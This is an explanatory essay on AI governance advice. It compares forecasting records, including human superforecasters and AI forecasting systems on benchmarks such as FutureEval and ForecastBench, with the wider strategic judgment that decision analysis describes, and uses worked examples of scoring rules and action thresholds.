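# Forecasting skill and strategic judgment in advice on AI governance

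## What strategic advice consists of and what a forecasting record measures

Forecasting, as researchers now practise it, means assigning a probability to a future event and later checking it against what happened. Since 2011, organisers of forecasting tournaments have asked thousands of people to do this for wars, elections, prices and new technologies. Some people are much better at it than others, and they tend to stay better from year to year. Language models now compete as well. Strategic advice is broader because it helps someone choose a course of action, and a forecast is only one of the things that person needs.

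The difference matters in AI governance, the field concerned with the laws, standards and institutions that shape how companies build AI and how people use it. Suppose a minister has to decide whether companies need a licence before they train the most capable AI models. An adviser with an outstanding forecasting record gives the minister a good estimate of how likely AI is to advance fast over the next few years. The minister still does not know what a licence would change, whether some other rule would work better, or how much lost benefit a given reduction in danger is worth. These questions call for strategic judgment, meaning the parts of advice beyond predicting events, and an excellent forecaster can still answer all of them badly.

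### How a forecasting record comes about

A forecasting record is built from questions that have a date and a rule by which anyone can later tell what the answer was. "Will AI become dangerous soon?" has neither. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gave AI systems a question with both in early 2026, when it asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Decision analysts call this requirement the "clarity test". Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, counted it among the field's tools, as a check that people know what they are talking about before they attach numbers to it. Even experienced question writers make mistakes. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions, one of them because an ambiguity left no clear answer.

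Forecasters then state probabilities, and the organisers compute a score once the outcomes are known. The most common score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Here is the calculation for an imaginary adviser with three questions.

| Question | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
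|---|---|---|---|
| Will parliament pass an AI bill this year? | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Will a certain company release a new model by June? | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Will two governments sign a testing agreement by March? | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

The gaps add up to 0.49, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.16. A perfect forecaster would score 0. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

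Squaring the error makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they actually believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability *p* but announces *q*. Their expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the last term depends on the announcement, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 70% but says 100% to sound decisive has an expected score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.21 they could expect by saying 70%.

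Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is valuable but easy to fake. In the Metaculus spring tournament, a third of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes. A participant who answered 33% to every one would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.22, without providing any information about any particular question. A good score requires both calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

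### Superforecasters

The best-known forecasting records come from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions. Most were about geopolitics, and most resolved in between a month and a year. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anybody in 2013. The organisers excluded questions that were too easy or too hard by choosing ones for which a reasonable forecast would be between 10% and 90%.

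The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won the forecasting tournament. Each year it called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them into teams for the following year. About 70% kept the status from one year to the next. If accuracy had been pure luck, only about 2% would have. Some of that persistence may come from working in teams, since the project found teams 23% more accurate than individuals. But the year-to-year correlation in accuracy across all forecasters was 0.65, which is hard to explain without a lasting difference in skill.

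The project used the original form of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, so its scores must be halved to match the scale above. On that scale, the best individual in the second year scored 0.07, about what a person would get by saying 93% each time and being right 93% of the time. Random guessing would have scored about 0.27. The imaginary adviser's 0.16 would rank near the middle of the participants, though three questions are far too few to rank anyone.

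Superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters predicting 100 days ahead. There is less evidence about longer horizons. Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years out and much less so at five, ten or twenty years. A licensing law could easily stay in force that long.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a "scaffold", which *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes as a program that uses prompts and tools to lead the model through a long research process. The company Cassi AI, for instance, built a system that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material and filters it, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model review the reasoning and choose a probability.

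The cleanest comparison of bots with people comes from FutureEval, a series of tournaments at Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on the platform, answer a sample of the bots' questions. In the spring 2026 season, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots answered during the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots on a separate set of questions, pooled each group's forecasts, and compared the two results. When a question resolves yes, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals'. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

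Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December that the professionals had beaten the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that gap is equivalent to the professionals giving the actual outcome a 70% probability and the bots giving it 69.8%. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, meaning that if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, equivalent to roughly 70% against 57%, and 1.25 points in spring 2026.

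The lack of a detectable gap does not quite prove that the best bots equal the professionals, because the spring margin of error still allowed a human lead of nearly five points. Individual rankings also slightly favour people. In the summer, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The result also applies only to the best bots, since a pool of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

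The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from statistical series such as share prices. The other half are "market questions", which come from public forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. In one-sided tests of equal accuracy, the p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, Cassi's, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Parity came sooner than the superforecasters had expected. In a survey that the institute published in February, the median superforecaster thought that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028,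 according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament-winning project, disputes what the parity finding means. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts two years before the newer models did and answered none of the same questions. Hatch wants a contest with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring for both sides. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although their usual accuracy depends heavily on discussion and updating.

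The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but its main objection is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the old baseline among its own caveats. The benchmark compares results across the two sets of questions by adjusting for difficulty, which on market questions means subtracting the squared error of the market's own price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed those scores and found that the entrants on the main leaderboard, human and machine, had a recent market price available when they made their forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, but neither clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The market half of ForecastBench therefore compares how much each side can improve on a price it already has.

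The objection about questions does not apply to FutureEval, because both sides answer the same ones. But its Metaculus professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, as Hatch also insists. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' "large margin" over the bots as evidence for the human side, although that description fits only the seasons up to mid-2025, not the two since. It also cited a Financial Times test on the narrow subject of US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market, while superforecasters, by the company's account, have consistently beaten the market. For now, the best AI forecasters seem about level with very good human ones on questions that resolve within months, but there has not yet been a broad contest against superforecasters working in their usual teams.

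Good probabilities are becoming easier for ministers to get. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, abandons the position, taken a year earlier, that language models could not compete with the best people. De Neufville now suspects that the real challenge may be using forecasts. A decision-maker often cannot tell what to do from the probability of one outcome alone, and needs to know why it is likely and what would make it more or less so.

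### The parts of advice

Decision analysis, a discipline that took shape in the 1960s, has a detailed account of what a decision-maker needs. Its practitioners use "decision quality" to mean how good a decision is when it is made, regardless of the outcome. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) lists six requirements: an appropriate frame, creative alternatives, relevant and reliable information, clear values and tradeoffs, sound reasoning, and commitment to action. The frame defines what the decision is about. Alternatives are what the decision-maker can do, information is what they know or believe but cannot control, and values are what they want. Reasoning combines those three into a choice.

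In this scheme, probabilities count as information. *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2024) cites a 70% chance that a technology will work and be available by next March as an example of information in usable form. A forecasting tournament produces statements of this kind, so everything it measures falls within one of the six requirements.

For policy advice, it helps to divide information into claims about how fast AI will advance and claims about what a licence would do about it, because the two rest on different evidence. Commitment to action is mostly the minister's responsibility. For an adviser, it becomes a test of whether an option has what the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) calls practicality. A choice that fits all the facts and values can still fail if it comes at the wrong time or if the people who must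 live with it refuse to. These changes produce a list of six parts.

| Part of advice | What it means for the minister | Does a tournament score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Is the problem how companies train models, or how people use them? Is it this minister's decision? | No |
| Options | What could the government do besides a licence or nothing? | No |
| Forecasts of events | How likely is fast AI progress? | Yes |
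| Effects of actions | How much harm would a licence prevent? | Seldom, and only in part |
| Values | How much forgone benefit is a given reduction in harm worth? | No |
| Choice under uncertainty | Which option should the minister take, given all of this and the doubts about it? | No |

Forecasting scores do not measure framing, because competitors are given their questions. Hatch, whose company takes its question topics from decision-makers, calls the writing of good questions "the part no leaderboard measures". The scores do not measure values either, because the Brier score weights every question alike. One of ForecastBench's market questions asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and an error there affects a forecaster's score exactly as much as an equal error about a war. Some tournaments ask conditional questions, such as how likely an accident is if a law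 passes, but the answer can differ from the effect of passing the law. A Brier score does not show whether people who forecast well are also good at the unscored parts of strategic advice, which is an empirical question.

The parts of strategic advice that a forecasting record does not score can decide the result. Spetzler and colleagues describe a company that had spent thirty years developing a way to extract oil from deep sands in Alberta. Its engineers kept proposing a demonstration plant with a refinery on the remote site, and management kept rejecting the proposals. When the board finally insisted on a full set of alternatives, the analysis favoured using the new extraction method and paying other firms to do the refining, which the engineers had not been advocating. A more accurate forecast of the oil price would have helped to judge the engineers' plan, but it would not have produced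 the better one. The story comes from consultants describing their own method, so it illustrates the point but is weak evidence of how often this happens.

The same consultants liken the six requirements to a chain, in which a decision can be no better than its weakest link. The comparison is useful because excellence in one requirement rarely makes up for a serious failure in another. If the best policy is missing from the list, the minister cannot choose it, however accurate the probabilities. Taken literally, though, the comparison is too strong. If a licence would be better than no rule whether AI advanced quickly or slowly, a bad forecast of its speed would not harm the choice between them.

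Decision analysts warn against judging a recommendation by how things turn out, which is how tournaments score forecasts. In an example from Spetzler and colleagues, a driver who gets home safely after too many drinks still made a bad decision. The National Academies guide makes the same point with poker, where the right play may win only 51% of the time and players use "resulting" as a scornful word for judging a play by the hand it lost. Luck affects single forecasts too, but a tournament averages it out over hundreds of questions, while the minister decides about licensing once or twice in a career. Even if the minister decided more often, nobody would observe what would have happened under the rejected policy, whereas the answer to a forecasting question eventually becomes public.

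### The minister's two options

In the simplest version of the minister's problem, the minister can either require a licence now for frontier training (the training of the most capable models) or make no rule, and AI progress may then prove fast or slow. The table gives the loss in each of the four cases, in arbitrary units. The numbers are invented, so their sizes are not evidence about real licensing.

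| | Fast AI progress | Slow AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| License frontier training now | 20 | 30 |
| Make no rule | 100 | 0 |

Losses in the fast column are harm, which comes to 100 units without a rule and 20 with a licence. Losses in the slow column are forgone benefits. If progress is slow, the models turn out not to be dangerous enough to need a licence, and requiring one loses 30 units by delaying or preventing useful products and research. Having no rule loses nothing in that case. A licence is therefore better by 80 units if progress is fast and worse by 30 if it is slow.

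The table lacks only the probability of fast progress, which a good forecaster can supply once someone defines "fast" precisely enough to pass the clarity test, for example as a certain score on a certain benchmark by a certain date. Everything else in the table already reflects someone's judgment, including the framing of the matter as one of licensing, the choice of only two options, the estimate that a licence prevents four-fifths of the harm, and the decision to give a unit of harm the same weight as a unit of forgone benefits. If a licence actually prevented only half the harm, the 20 in the table should be 50, and an adviser could have a flawless record of forecasting the speed of AI progress without noticing the mistake.

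## How an accurate forecast improves a decision

The minister's problem involves other predictions besides the speed of AI progress. The 20 units of harm that remain under a licence, for example, are a prediction about what would happen if the government required one. One commenter equated good judgment with good forecasting in the discussion of *Judgement as a key need in EA*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways of doing good. Apart from basic values, the commenter wrote, "it all comes down to prediction skill in some sense". The argument starts from consequentialism, the view that only its consequences make an action good or bad. If that is right, someone who predicts the consequences of each action more accurately will choose better actions, other things being equal.

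The commenter also argued that the skills that seem to lie outside forecasting are part of it. The commenter saw picking the right question as the same work superforecasters do when they break a hard question into easier ones, only at a higher level, and deciding which errors would be worst as planning for catastrophes, which a good forecaster would do anyway. People who work on policy sometimes make a similar claim. According to fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, "Every policy proposal is a prediction about how the future will transpire."

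At the other extreme, some people think forecasting is a tiny part of judgment. In *How Can Good Generalist Judgment Be Differentiated From Forecasting*, Linch (2020) asked users of the same forum for concrete differences between the two. A user called weeatquince gave the most popular answer, which put forecasting at "maybe about 1%" of good judgment and listed nearly forty other abilities, such as setting a direction, designing solutions and knowing whom to trust. The 1% is a figure of speech, and another participant objected that many of the abilities belong to forecasting. Some clearly do, including looking for contrary evidence and allowing for regression to the mean. In a more useful answer, Linch divides good judgment into forming a good enough picture of the world and making good decisions with it, and connects forecasting directly only to the first.

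Much of this disagreement is about what counts as "forecasting". The commenter who reduced judgment to prediction meant predictions of what one's own action would change compared with not acting, and conceded that nobody will ever be able to calibrate these as well as tournament forecasts. So even if all judgment apart from values were prediction, a forecasting record would measure only the kind that tournaments can score.

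### Expected loss

Decision theorists usually compare options by their expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses, weighted by probability. For an option *a*:

expected loss of *a* = Σ *P*ₐ(*s*) × *L*(*a*, *s*)

The sum is over the possible outcomes *s*. *P*ₐ(*s*) is the probability of *s* if the minister chooses *a*, and *L*(*a*, *s*) is the loss in that case. The best option has the lowest expected loss.

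The minister's table is based on the assumption that a licence would not affect the speed of AI progress, so the probability of fast progress, *p*, is the same for both options. Licensing has an expected loss of 20*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 30 − 10*p*, and making no rule has an expected loss of 100*p*. If a forecaster puts fast progress at 40%, the expected losses are 26 and 40, so the minister should require a licence.

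The formula supports part of the claim that judgment is prediction. Once the options and losses are fixed, nobody can do better on average than someone who acts on the true probabilities. Replacing a forecast with the true probabilities therefore never worsens the expected result, and sometimes improves it a lot.

But the formula can only compare the options that the minister already has. Even a very good predictor couldn't forecast the results of every conceivable policy, because there are far too many, so somebody has to think of the few that deserve a forecast. *Judgement as a key need in EA* calls forecasting and judgment closely related, but counts "picking the right questions" as a part of judgment that forecasting does not cover. Breaking a question into smaller ones only helps once someone has chosen a question worth breaking up.

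The losses depend partly on values, which the commenter had set aside from the start.

### The action threshold

For a simple protective measure, the formula reduces to a rule of thumb. Suppose protection costs *C* whether or not the danger arrives, and prevents a loss of *L* if it does. The expected loss is *C* with protection and *pL* without it, so protection is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. This ratio is the action threshold. If protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, the threshold is 10%.

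The minister's case needs a slightly more general rule, because the table counts a cost for the licence only if progress is slow. The threshold is the loss from acting needlessly, divided by the sum of that loss and the net saving from acting when necessary. For the licence, that is 30/(30 + 80), or about 27%. For the simple measure, it is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%, as before.

A probability changes the minister's choice only if it crosses the threshold. Forecasts of 30% and 95% both favour a licence, while forecasts of 25% and 30% lead to opposite choices. The threshold depends on the other figures in the table. If a licence prevented only half the harm, the threshold would rise to 37.5%, and a forecast of 30% would favour making no rule.

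A decision-maker can calculate what a forecast is worth before hearing it. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 40% chance of fast progress and plans to require a licence, with an expected loss of 26. A well-calibrated forecaster will report either 30% or 60%. Both are above 27%, so the minister will require the licence either way, and the forecast is worth nothing to this decision. A second well-calibrated forecaster will report either 10% or 60%. A report of 10%, which has a 40% chance, would persuade the minister to make no rule and cut the expected loss from 29 to 10. The second forecast is therefore worth 40% of that saving, or 7.6 units. Perfect foresight would be worth 18.

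### How a better score can go with worse decisions

A particular decision depends only on whether the forecast is above or below a threshold, so a forecaster can have a better Brier score than a rival and still lead to worse decisions. Suppose an official faces 100 separate decisions, in each of which protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. The true risk is 15% in 80 of them and 90% in the other 20. The official protects whenever the forecast is above 10%.

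| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in the 80 cases with a true risk of 15% | 8% | 15% |
| Forecast in the 20 cases with a true risk of 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Expected Brier score | 0.124 | 0.128 |
| Expected loss in the 80 cases | 1,200 | 800 |
| Expected loss in the 20 cases | 200 | 200 |
| Total expected loss | 1,400 | 1,000 |

The expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², where *p* is now the true risk and *q* the forecast. A's forecasts have an expected score of 0.1324 in each of the 80 cases and 0.09 in each of the 20, while B's have 0.1275 and 0.13. Averaged over all 100 cases, A's score is slightly better.

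A's forecast of 8% is only 7 points too low, but it falls below the threshold for protection, while the true probability of 15% is above it. The official therefore leaves 80 cases unprotected and loses an average of 15 in each, when protection would have cost 10. B's forecast of 70% is 20 points too low, but the error does no harm because the official should choose protection at either 70% or 90%.

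Someone who knew every true risk would also protect in all 100 cases and lose 1,000. Someone who knew only the average risk, 30%, and forecast it every time would do the same, despite a Brier score of 0.21, far worse than A's or B's. Here the official would lose less by ignoring A and protecting every time.

This ranking depends on the threshold for acting, though. If protection cost 80, the official would act only on a forecast above 80%. B's 70% would then be the harmful error, and following B would cost 3,000, compared with 2,800 for A. Neither forecaster is the better adviser for every purpose, so an official cannot use a single score to decide which of them to hire.

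### Which decisions a score represents

A gets the better Brier score because the score covers a whole range of possible decisions. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains this in terms of regret, the difference between the loss from the option chosen and the loss from the option that would have been best given what happened. In the example, needless protection brings a regret of 10. Failing to protect against a loss that then happens brings a regret of 90, because protection would have meant a loss of 10 anyway. Apart from a constant factor, the Brier score is the average regret of people with every possible threshold from 0 to 100%, weighted equally.

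In the 80 lower-risk cases, A misleads people whose thresholds lie between 8% and 15%. In the 20 higher-risk cases, B misleads people whose thresholds lie between 70% and 90%. B's range is almost three times as wide, and the largest mistakes within it are worse, so B's errors do more harm in total even though they occur in fewer cases. But only A misleads an official whose threshold is 10%.

Other proper scoring rules weight the thresholds differently. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that, under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of scores for single thresholds. The result goes back to work by Mark Schervish in 1989. A tournament organiser who chooses a rule is therefore also choosing, perhaps without realising it, which decisions count most.

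The logarithmic score, for instance, which penalises forecasters by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, puts most weight on extreme thresholds. It counts a threshold of 1% about 25 times as heavily as one of 50%. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who rejected this because it makes giving zero probability to something extremely improbable "an unforgivable sin". His objection is reasonable for many everyday purposes, but weaker for a government worried about rare catastrophes, whose threshold may well be 1% or lower. Even so, changing the rule does not guarantee the right ranking. In the example, the logarithmic score would still put A ahead of B, by 0.425 to 0.426, where lower is better.

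A more direct remedy is to score forecasters only on the thresholds that matter. Medical statisticians had criticised the Brier score for averaging over thresholds that no doctor would use. A doctor deciding whether a patient needs a lymph node biopsy, for example, might act at a risk between 5% and 20%. Flores and colleagues responded with a version of the score that averages regret over a chosen range. Over the 5% to 20% range, B makes no avoidable errors and A does, so B scores better. In AI governance, it is difficult to agree on the range because the threshold depends on losses that people dispute.

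If one forecaster has lower regret than another at every threshold, everyone should prefer that forecaster, however they weigh false alarms against missed events. Dimitriadis and colleagues found such a case among forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017, where the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration beat the Korean Space Weather Agency at every threshold. But the Korean forecasts' rank against a model from Trinity College Dublin depended on the score. The Korean forecasts had a better Brier score (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinitely worse logarithmic score, which happens when a forecaster declares something impossible and it then occurs.

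Other studies have also found that the ranking of forecasters can change with the decision threshold. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) reanalysed a set of probability forecasters and found four who were each the best in the group at some threshold. In a simulation in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), the forecaster who made the best use of the available information was at least as good as the rest at every threshold, but the ranking of the other, imperfect forecasters depended on which threshold the score targeted. A large lead in overall accuracy is therefore good news for most users, but a particular user may not learn much from a narrow lead between two imperfect forecasters.

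### Two weather models and three decisions

Weather forecasters can check this with real data because they find out each day what the weather was. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared two systems' forecasts for 2021, up to 15 days ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' standard system runs a physical simulation of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting points. ArchesWeatherGen is a machine-learning model trained on past weather. Each system produced 50 possible futures for every forecast. They performed about equally well on the usual overall measures, including one that extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature, with small differences at some time horizons.

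Raeth and Ludwig then gave the forecasts to simulated decision-makers, who always took the action with the lowest expected cost. In the first task, a farmer had to decide whether to protect plants from frost. The researchers varied the temperature at which the plants die, from −4°C to 4°C, and the cost of needless protection relative to the cost of losing the plants. The second task had the same structure, but the decision was whether to protect people from heat, with critical temperatures between 30°C and 38°C. In the third, a wind power company had to either promise a certain output or switch its turbines off, and it paid a penalty for any shortfall.

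For each decision they recorded the cost and the "cost gap", which is the difference between the cost the forecast led the decision-maker to expect and the actual cost. If a farmer expects a cost of 2 and the actual cost is 5, the gap is 3. A small gap means the decision-maker can trust the forecast when budgeting for an action as well as when choosing one.

The ranking of the two models reversed most clearly in the frost task. At 15 days ahead, farmers with hardy plants did better with the machine-learning model, whose cost gap was up to 19% smaller and costs up to 15% lower than the physical model's. Farmers with sensitive plants did better with the physical model, because the machine-learning model's gap was up to 15% larger and its costs up to 11% higher. These farmers differed only in the temperature and the costs that mattered to them. In the heat task at 10 days ahead, the machine-learning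 model's gap was up to 18% smaller and its costs up to 9% lower when the critical temperature was high.

The wind task showed only small differences, and which model had the smaller gap varied with the time horizon. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because the company's decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds, so the task tests much the same thing as an overall score. If they are right, overall accuracy is a good guide for someone with many varied decisions but a poorer one for someone like the minister, whose single decision depends on one part of the range.

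The percentages are the largest differences among many settings, and the researchers invented the costs to represent plausible users. They also checked the two systems against different records of the actual weather, which may have contributed to the differences. They tested whether one system's forecasts ran too warm or too cold, and found no sign of such a bias at the horizons where the gaps differed most. The study is good evidence that systems with similar scores can differ noticeably in their value to a user, but it doesn't show that scores are useless, since both systems were good to begin with.

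### Accuracy and betting returns

Prophet Arena, a benchmark from researchers at the University of Chicago and elsewhere, offers a similar comparison for AI forecasters. It takes questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a contract's price roughly reflects the probability the market gives the event. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) scored 23 language models and model variants on 1,367 events. They calculated each one's Brier score and the return it would have earned by betting a dollar on every contract, on whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast, with a return of 1 meaning breaking even.

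A worked example in the paper shows how the two measures can conflict. An event has a true probability of 60%, and the market prices it at 50 cents. One forecaster says 45% and another says 90%. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.26 against 0.33, but bets against the event and loses 10 cents per contract on average. The second forecaster's estimate is much too high, but she bets on the event and gains 10 cents per contract on average. The market price works like the official's 10% threshold, because the choice of bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below it.

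The actual rankings differ a great deal. These are three of the 24 entries, which include the market price itself as a forecaster:

| Model | Brier score (rank) | Return per dollar (rank) | 95% interval for the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.184 (1st) | 0.943 (6th) | 0.901 to 0.985 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (10th) | 0.982 (1st) | 0.889 to 1.075 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 (16th) | 0.970 (2nd) | 0.866 to 1.074 |

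Across all 24 entries, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.17, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The returns don't show that GPT-4o was a better guide for bettors than GPT-5, because the intervals overlap so much that the order by return could easily be luck. A few long shots dominate the returns. UChicago Computer Science's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes one in which the model o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning when the market gave it 11%, and Toronto's victory paid nine times the stake. When Yang and colleagues adjusted the returns for this volatility, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from first place to 14th. None of the models broke even. About three-quarters of the events were in sport.

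The example proves that accuracy and profit don't always go together, but the data are too noisy to show how often this happens. In an interview published as The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Dan Schwarz, the head of the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, says that most money in financial and prediction markets comes from strategies other than forecasting, such as exploiting price differences or reacting first to news, and that it isn't clear whether superforecasters can beat the market. Profit is also an odd test of usefulness, because it depends on knowing something that other traders don't, whereas a minister can benefit from a forecast that everyone else already has.

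### Whether better forecasts have improved real decisions

In principle, an accurate forecast improves a decision when it moves the decision-maker across a threshold in the right direction. Whether this happens often in practice became a public dispute in 2026, when a former number one on the forecasting site Manifold argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that philanthropists should stop funding forecasting. The critic estimated that funders connected with effective altruism had spent close to $100 million on it. The critic credited other spending with freeing hens from cages and saving lives from malaria, but saw no comparable list of decisions that forecasts had demonstrably improved. The critic also argued that forecasting lacks a clear problem to solve, and that people mistake it for useful work because they enjoy it.

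The critic also argued that decision-makers would spend heavily on teams to answer their own questions if forecasts were very valuable to them, whereas most of the funding has gone to platforms and tools. But according to Schwarz, OpenAI hired superforecasters when it was evaluating the release of GPT-4, and Google DeepMind later did so for Gemini. Even so, when Schwarz imagines having a superforecaster on hand for any problem, Schwarz concludes that one would probably get some use out of them, "though it's not exactly clear what".

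The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, replied that much of the effect is confidential, but that the institute has informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards and has advised senior US national security officials. In the institute's most concrete public example, participants in one of its tournaments predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, told the institute that this prediction played a part in its decision to invite grant proposals for better benchmarks, and it cites the tournament in its public explanation.

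That example is stronger evidence than the citations in newspapers and official reports that the institute also lists, because it connects a forecast to a change in action. Officials can cite a forecast that is nowhere near their action threshold. The example doesn't show whether the new benchmarks led to anything better, and another participant in the dispute complained that the field assumes its influence is beneficial. One participant went further and suggested that the institute might have made AI companies' policies worse, because its superforecasters had put the risk of human extinction from AI very low. The confidential cases may be stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot assess them, and both the institute and its funders have reasons to see them favourably.

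Funders' use of forecasts does not establish whether forecasts improve their decisions. Open Philanthropy, which made forecasting a separate area of its grantmaking in 2024, reported that it found forecasts useful in its own decisions and that its staff often predicted the main outcomes of grants they approved. Staff can learn from such predictions later, whether or not the predictions changed which grants they made. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* argues that even organisations that champion forecasting struggle to use it in their own decisions. But a forecast can be worth seeking when it leaves the decision unchanged. The second forecaster in the minister's example was worth consulting even though there was a 60% chance that the answer would only confirm the plan.

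The institute's chief executive conceded several of the criticisms, saying that the effect of forecasting research had fallen far short of what they had hoped and that it remained hard to connect forecasts about policies with what decision-makers need. They had also been disappointed by the accuracy of experts and superforecasters on AI capabilities, because both groups often underestimated progress. Underestimates are dangerous for a minister with a threshold of 27%, because an estimate that is slightly too low can, like forecaster A's 8%, lead the minister to impose no rule when a licence is justified.

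They suggested judging the field the way think tanks and public data projects are judged, since their benefits are also spread out and hard to trace. The comparison is fair, but it lowers the standard of proof without providing evidence that the field is useful. A better test would be to give forecasts to some decision-makers but not others and compare their choices. A researcher involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, said in the discussion that they knew of no randomised trials but were working on one.

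## Choosing the question and generating the options

Forecasts may have changed few decisions partly because they often answer questions that the decision-maker did not ask. In the tournament that produced the superforecasters, competitors could pick which questions to answer, but the US intelligence community selected the list, which ranged from the price of oil to changes of leadership in Zimbabwe (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). In the minister's case, the minister or an adviser has to choose the questions and think of the policies to compare.

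### Deciding what matters

In 2026 a strategy adviser argued that people expect the wrong kind of help from forecasting. On this view forecasting is evaluative, because it tests claims and answers existing questions, while strategy has to start with the generative work of deciding what deserves attention and what could happen or be done. Every decision-maker has a picture of what matters in their situation and what they can ignore, even if they have never stated it. That picture depends on their goals and position, so no outsider can write one list of important questions for everybody. Yet outsiders write most forecasting questions, and a more accurate answer to one of them changes neither the decision-maker's picture nor what they do.

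The adviser gives the example of the bidding war for the media company Warner, when people could bet on the winner in prediction markets. A large shareholder such as BlackRock had little use for the odds alone, because it needed to know how the deal would affect the share price and the rest of the industry. The adviser also cites Dominic Cummings, who advised the British prime minister during the Covid pandemic, and says some of the most useful material Cummings received explained what was happening without making a forecast. An explanation of how a virus spreads, unlike a forecast of case numbers, suggests ways to stop it.

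These examples illustrate the argument but don't test it. Part of the argument is also too strong, because an unrequested forecast can still alarm a minister enough to change what they pay attention to.

A former policy adviser at the British Treasury, who now runs an organisation that trains officials in forecasting, describes a more practical obstacle. A minister's private office and senior officials check written advice first, and they are likely to send back a bare percentage as too technical. If the number gets through, the minister may not know what to do with it. The adviser had worked with ministers who could not read a graph properly. The adviser adds that senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. People who build AI forecasting tools have likewise told the adviser that once a tool works reasonably well, its users want help finding the right questions more than they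 want probabilities.

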